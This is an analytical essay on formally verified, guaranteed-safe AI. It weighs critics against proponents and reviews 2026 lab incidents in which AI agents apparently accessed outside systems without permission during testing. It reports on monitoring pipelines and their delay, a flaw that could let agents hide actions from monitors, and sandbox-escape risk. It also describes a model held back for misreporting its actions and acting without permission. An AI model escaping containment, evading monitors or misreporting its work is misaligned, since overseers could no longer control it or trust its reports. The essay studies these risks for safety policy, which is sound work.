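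Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library used by about a million developers, likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several approaches. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that AI models are far too large to verify directly. If researchers instead prove that a system is safe in a world model, he says, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". They still have to convince people that the world model matches reality, and he would rather they spent that time working out what could go wrong. He also expects machine learning to outperform verified software at many tasks, which leaves a risk that verification doesn't address.

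### How Ammann and Omohundro reply

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replies that a world model can be imprecise as long as it isn't wrong in the dangerous direction. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees can support a safety proof.

She applies this to viruses. Instead of simulating a whole body, scientists could check whether any of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell through the proteins on the cell's surface. If none can, she argues, the virus cannot infect people. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepts that it is beyond current capabilities. The test is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson points out that someone could instead insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

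Ammann would also monitor the system in use and switch to a backup if reality departed from the model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and a monitor checks whether it is. However, monitoring helps only if it detects the error early enough for the backup to recover.

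Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal for proof-checking chips, would leave the inside of large models unverified and put a gatekeeper between them and the world. For machines that make DNA, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a proof would establish that the machine can't make anything else. He says he never proposed software that decides which sequences are safe. His approach is much more feasible than what the critics describe, but it leaves that judgement, the hardest one, to the board.

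The two sides agree about more than the tone of the debate suggests:

| Person | Where guarantees could work | Where they are unsuitable or unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Dickson | Code for spacecraft and infrastructure; simplified models used by cars and drones | Physical outcomes, harmful DNA, misinformation, loss of control over AI |
| Hatfield-Dodds | Verified software, wherever it performs better than machine learning | The inside of AI models; poorly understood parts of the world |
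| Ammann | Power grids, supply chains, research processes, software security | Chatbots; outcomes that depend on individual people |
| Omohundro | Gatekeepers that enforce a specification or an approved list | The inside of large models; deciding which DNA is safe |

The main disagreement is about physical systems that scientists understand well, such as power grids. Nobody in the table expects a proof that a chatbot's conversations are harmless.

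### Limiting what the AI can tell people

Ammann nevertheless says that guaranteed-safe AI is meant for systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. She proposes to stop them from communicating freely. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or decline to answer, so each decision would convey at most one bit of information, which is too little to persuade anyone.

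In the blackout example, the operator would ask the assistant for the highest relay limit that keeps the line within its temperature rating. The assistant would return a number with a proof that it is the highest, instead of writing emails whose arguments the engineer might find convincing.

Ammann would allow a looser version in which several answers are acceptable. If 1,024 schedules for the power stations all met the specification, the AI's choice among them could convey up to 10 bits. Over a year, an AI that answered or declined once an hour could convey up to 8,760 bits, enough for a short letter if someone knew how to decode it.

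This would be a strong defence against persuasion, but it rules out most of what people use language models for. A participant in the discussion asked Ammann what fraction of economically valuable work would fit these limits. The answer matters for adoption because it largely determines how much value a developer gives up by choosing the guaranteed design.

Hatfield-Dodds makes a related complaint that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and about the dangers of advanced AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He acknowledges that the two arguments often come from different people. He also says he would love to see a demonstration project, which ARIA's cancelled second phase of applications might have provided.

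### Parts as a stepping stone

Even if small verified parts don't cover the worst dangers, they might make it easier to build systems that do. Programmers would learn to write specifications, tools would improve, and customers would get used to relying on proofs. Bhargavan says his company aims to start small and extend the verified code until it covers as much as possible.

Shared tools are the best support for this view. Vin and colleagues checked their proofs about braking in Lean, which OpenAI also used for its Navier–Stokes proof. Writing those braking proofs by hand took significant time, but an AI coding agent wrote the proofs for a similarly complex drone in a few minutes. Making proofs easier to write in one field therefore does seem to help in others.

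The cost of large systems is a reason for doubt. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, states in *microkernels really do improve security* (2018) that verification effort grows with the square of a program's size. By that rule, a single program ten times as large as seL4 would take 100 times as much work to verify, while ten separate programs of seL4's size would take only ten times as much, plus the work of proving that they fit together. (AI-written proofs may have changed the rule since then.)

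Building from parts therefore takes much less work when the connections between them are simple. The connections may be hard to keep simple in a world model of a power grid, because a fault on one line changes the flow of power on many others.

No direct evidence shows that adopting parts leads to adopting full architectures, mainly because hardly any full architectures exist. Project Everest is the closest to a test, and its adopters kept the small parts while Microsoft replaced the larger system. Skills and tools from verified software also can't provide the missing data on how a grid behaves in rare conditions.

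### Parts as false assurance

The opposite worry is that verified parts make people feel safer than they are, and so reduce demand for anything better. "Formally verified" is an impressive label, and few customers will ask which parts of a product it applies to.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs. In February 2026, Bhargavan, whose company develops one of the libraries, wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. That is no longer true if the four later findings are right.

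Kobeissi also compared the libraries with Amazon's verified cryptography and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented what the proofs covered and in whether they reran the proofs after each change. Clear documentation could therefore prevent some of the false assurance, but a bank's customers are unlikely to read the documentation for its encryption code.

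These cases show that people can overestimate what a proof covers. There is no direct evidence that this has made companies or regulators less interested in broader guarantees. To find out, researchers could compare what similar companies spend on testing, monitoring and other safeguards before and after they adopt a verified part.

Small verified parts can also reduce demand for a full architecture without misleading anyone, as the cheap warning system did on British railways. If verified permissions stop most of the ordinary accidents with AI agents, the remaining reason to pay for a full architecture is to prevent rare disasters, whose risk is the hardest to estimate.

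### Counting the incidents that parts would have stopped

The most useful evidence would be a count of the serious AI incidents that a given set of verified parts would have prevented. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) provide a good model in *The Jury Is In*. They took all 115 critical Linux vulnerabilities recorded by late 2017 and asked how each would have affected an operating system built on a small kernel like seL4. Two of them judged each vulnerability independently, and the third decided when those two disagreed.

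The three researchers concluded that 96 per cent of the 115 vulnerabilities would no longer have been critical in a system divided into isolated parts. A verified kernel would have eliminated 40 per cent completely, and an unverified one 29 per cent. Verification was therefore needed to eliminate only about 13 of the vulnerabilities, and most of the benefit came from the isolation. Vulnerabilities that are no longer critical can still do harm. According to *OS Structure vs Security* (Heiser, 2018), 38 per cent would still have let an attacker steal or alter some information. The researchers had an interest in the result, since they worked at the institutions that developed seL4.

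A similar study of AI could work like this:

1. Researchers fix the set of parts in advance, for example verified encryption, permissions and a sandbox.
2. They take every serious incident from a public record over a fixed period, so that nobody can choose convenient cases. The AI incidents of 2026 would be a natural start.
3. Independent judges decide whether the parts would have prevented each incident, reduced the harm or made no difference.
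4. The judges also decide whether unverified versions of the same parts would have done as well.
5. The researchers weight each incident by its harm.

Weighting incidents by the harm they caused could reverse the conclusion. Suppose the verified parts would have stopped 60 of 100 incidents, but the other 40 caused 90 per cent of the harm. The parts would seem to cover most of the problem if we only counted incidents, but they would have prevented only 10 per cent of the harm.

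Small verified parts would deserve much more credit than the main objection gives them if most of the harm came from stolen credentials, escaped programs and forbidden actions. But if bad advice, persuasion and other permitted actions caused most of it, wide adoption of these parts would be little evidence of safety. Even a count of past harms that favoured small parts would probably overstate their protection, because an attacker or a capable AI system that finds one route blocked may try another. The count would also leave out the catastrophes that guaranteed-safe AI is meant to prevent, because they have not happened.

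## Whether ordinary AI still seems safe enough after the incidents of 2026

The sceptical case depends on the people who choose AI systems finding ordinary AI adequate. That became harder to assume in 2026, because agents from two leading laboratories accessed outside systems without permission.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents took part. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. In September one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier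 AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists another report, from 9 October, on unintended actions by its models in evaluations and internal use.

The best-known incidents happened while the laboratories were testing or training models, not while customers were using them, so a customer could read about all of them and still reasonably think the product was safe enough. The organisations on OpenAI's list were in a different position because the agents reached them whether or not they were OpenAI customers.

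### Customers kept buying

The incidents don't seem to have hurt sales. A report in mid-August put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue above $40 billion, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. These figures are uncertain, but they would be hard to reconcile with a fall in demand. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter under his first name, noted Anthropic's stock market flotation on 19 November (Zvi, in *AI #195*). OpenAI and Anthropic had also just released new flagship models.

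Customers use ordinary AI for some serious work. In its 2026 Public Benefit Report, Anthropic describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, Claude turned clinic registers into dashboards that revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Anthropic chose these examples to show its products at their best. People still decide how to respond to the outbreak in each case, so the examples don't show that anyone would let ordinary AI run a hospital or a power grid alone.

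Continued sales are also a poor measure of confidence when buyers have few alternatives. Nobody sells a guaranteed-safe model that can write an outbreak report, so a health agency worried about Claude could use another unverified model or go back to writing reports by hand.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

In July, Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims people don't want, as very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raises this to "low rather than very low" and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures.

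Anthropic released the model anyway. Three weeks later it released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or beat the earlier model on many evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the rating at low. The company had lost some confidence in its models, but evidently not enough to stop selling them.

The reasoning behind the rating is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Four of its claims are roughly these:

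- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide from testers.
- The expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model did have such misalignment, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

The remaining risk depends on what probabilities the verbal estimates stand for. If the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 2 per cent and safeguards would prevent a catastrophe 60 per cent of the time, the remaining risk is 0.8 per cent. If the figures are 10 and 50 per cent, it is 5 per cent. In Dalrymple's game, a developer that believed the risk was 0.8 per cent would give up nothing for a guaranteed design, while one that believed it was 5 per cent would give up about 4 per cent of the value.

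Anthropic acknowledges that the argument could be wrong. Models might hide their abilities better than it believes, their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, and they might detect tests more often than it thinks. The last possibility is a particular problem because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would make ordinary AI look safer than it is.

A model can also become better behaved and more dangerous at the same time. In April, Zvi explained in *Claude Mythos* Anthropic's view that Mythos could be both its most aligned model so far and the one whose failures would do the most harm. People give a more capable model more important work and watch it less. If it fails half as often but each failure does ten times as much harm, the expected harm is five times as great.

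### Dalrymple's change of mind

Dalrymple has become much more optimistic about ordinary models. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even with no further progress in alignment research. The old estimate was close to the 50 per cent risk of an accident in his thesis.

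He explained why in two online dialogues, published under the name davidad. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he tells Vals that models now understand human values well enough to be "in the right basin", meaning that further improvement will probably bring their values closer to good ones, even though they aren't there yet. He still calls a risk of 5–8 per cent unacceptable. In *Dialogue*, he and Alfour debate whether models have really grasped what it means to be good. Dalrymple says that alignment has turned out "much much easier than I had thought", but agrees that models often try to deceive their users.

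Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quotes him as telling The Guardian that "we can't assume these systems are reliable". He says the science needed to make them reliable probably won't be ready in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing is to control and limit the damage. This is compatible with his optimism, because a model could have broadly good values and still make too many mistakes to balance a power grid.

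His new estimate nevertheless weakens the self-interested case for a full architecture. Extinction is a narrower event than the accident in his game, but his estimate of 5–8 per cent is far below the 34 per cent at which, on his original assumptions, an agreement to use guaranteed designs becomes stable. He gave all these opinions before the summer's incidents, which may have changed his mind again.

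Other researchers had doubts even then. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. Russell said that companies would have to make AI millions of times safer to bring its risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

By autumn, some of the people closest to the models were saying publicly that the companies' precautions were inadequate. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October and said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Zvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson worries mainly about ordinary harms rather than extinction. Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their most advanced unreleased models might be too capable to release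 safely, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. People who resign or talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues, so it is hard to say how common these views are.

### What the laboratories stopped

Both laboratories stopped some of their work:

| When (2026) | What stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
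| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| September | OpenAI's training of its most capable models, and their internal use of tools | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
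| September | OpenAI's planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November |

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7 per cent of a year. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security standards also caused "significant costs and delays" to research. This was a real sacrifice when rivals release new models every few weeks. But OpenAI also had its reputation to protect, so the pauses are not an exact measure of how much danger it saw.

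OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows how well ordinary testing can work. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI held the model back because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's testers noticed these problems, and the company cancelled the release without needing a formal proof. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

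But OpenAI also gave up fairly little with this decision. It could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and it hoped to reuse the same base model for later versions. It replaced the cancelled model within eight weeks. Giving up one upgrade is much easier than accepting a slower design for every model.

### More monitoring, not more proof

OpenAI spent heavily on ordinary safeguards after the incidents. Its expanded monitoring works roughly like this:

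1. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity as it produces each token.
2. If they detect something suspicious, automated investigators examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a concern.
4. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

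According to Help Net Security, this adds an estimated 20 per cent to the inference computing that OpenAI monitors. That is close to the 23.7 per cent that Anthropic accepted for its first constitutional classifiers, which also came with no guarantee.

A monitor of this kind mostly catches an agent after it has begun to misbehave. If an agent acted every ten seconds and the staff used both half-hours, the agent could take 360 actions before anyone stopped it. A gatekeeper would check each action before it happened.

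OpenAI also strengthened the isolation around its models, restricted their network access and had teams of AI agents attack its defences. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's approach as defence in depth, built from alignment, sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes similar safeguards, including monitoring, sandboxes, blocking classifiers and human review of code.

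Other companies responded in the same way. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions an open-source Nvidia platform with layers of security meant to keep agents inside their sandboxes. In August, the Russian magazine Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reported that Nvidia had also started an alliance of more than 100 organisations to write safety standards for agents.

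These descriptions include no formally verified containment, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to have bought any. This is only weak evidence that they have none, because companies seldom publish details of their security. ARIA funds work on containing agents, but this is public research funding rather than a purchase by a laboratory.

Money was probably not the main obstacle. At OpenAI's rate, a company that monitored $1 billion worth of computing a year would spend $200 million on monitoring. Even at $100 a line, well above the apparent cost of the xv6 proof, the same amount would pay for proofs covering 2 million lines of code. Larger programs may cost more per line, but a sandbox can be a small program.

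The range of weaknesses each approach covers may have mattered more. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of what its own attacking agents found. Some of the weaknesses were flaws in open-source software, which a verified replacement might have removed. Others were services that OpenAI had configured badly, and a proof about a program's code usually doesn't cover how people set the program up. Monitoring can catch an agent that exploits either kind of weakness. OpenAI could also set up monitoring within weeks, at a time when it wanted to resume training.

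### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's most ambitious response came in September, when *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

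According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the proposed review requires someone from another team to look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

A safety case offers less certainty than a proof. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was "probably infeasible", but that a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

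A safety case could give a laboratory a reason to adopt verified parts. Suppose the laboratory argues in its safety case that an agent escapes its sandbox in one training run in 100, and that the monitor misses one escape in 50. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 5,000. A verified sandbox that let an agent escape in only one run in 1,000 would reduce this to one in 50,000.

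The person writing the dissenting report would dispute that the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. An agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be clever enough to hide from the monitor. If the monitor missed half of such escapes, the original risk would be one in 200 instead of one in 5,000. The verified sandbox would still cut that risk tenfold, to one in 2,000, but the original estimate would have been 25 times too low.

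This objection is plausible. The Straits Times reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies from earlier years in which leading developers promised to halt development if their safeguards weren't good enough. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge of this kind. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

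Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. But the policy requires regular risk reports, and it gives the chief executive, the board and others a chance to block big advances in capability. Those reports let outsiders see Anthropic's risk rating rise from very low to low.

In August, six months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused some of its training. The two decisions can be reconciled because the old pledge could have required a long halt while rivals continued, whereas the August pause covered only some environments and lasted a few weeks. Both laboratories seem willing to accept a small disadvantage alone but not to commit in advance to a large one.

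OpenAI now makes that argument openly. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary that may be unreliable, reports that the company said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model, but it didn't specify the exact threshold. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to Zvi. Like a law, the body's standards would create demand for proof only if they didn't accept monitoring and red-teaming as sufficient evidence.

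### Whether the alarm will last

Concern about the incidents lasted at least until late November, but OpenAI halted training for less than two weeks in September. Verified engineering usually takes much longer than that. Amazon needed four years to replace its authorisation engine. Suppose there is an even chance each year that managers lose interest in a project and cut its budget. A four-year project then has about a 6 per cent chance of being finished, while a 102-day project like the xv6 proof has about an 82 per cent chance.

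A frightened company may therefore care more about faster proofs than cheaper ones. A laboratory could plausibly finish a small verified sandbox before its managers moved on, especially if AI wrote most of the proofs. To finish a full architecture, it would have to keep working through several changes of mood and several new models that each seemed safe enough.

The pauses also give developers a financial reason to want better containment. When OpenAI stops training after an escape, it loses money even if no outside organisation charges it anything. Suppose each day of delay costs it $10 million, and it expects one 11-day pause a year. A verified sandbox that halved the chance of such a pause would be worth $55 million a year to the company. This reason to pay for the sandbox would disappear if OpenAI came to treat escapes as routine and kept training after them.
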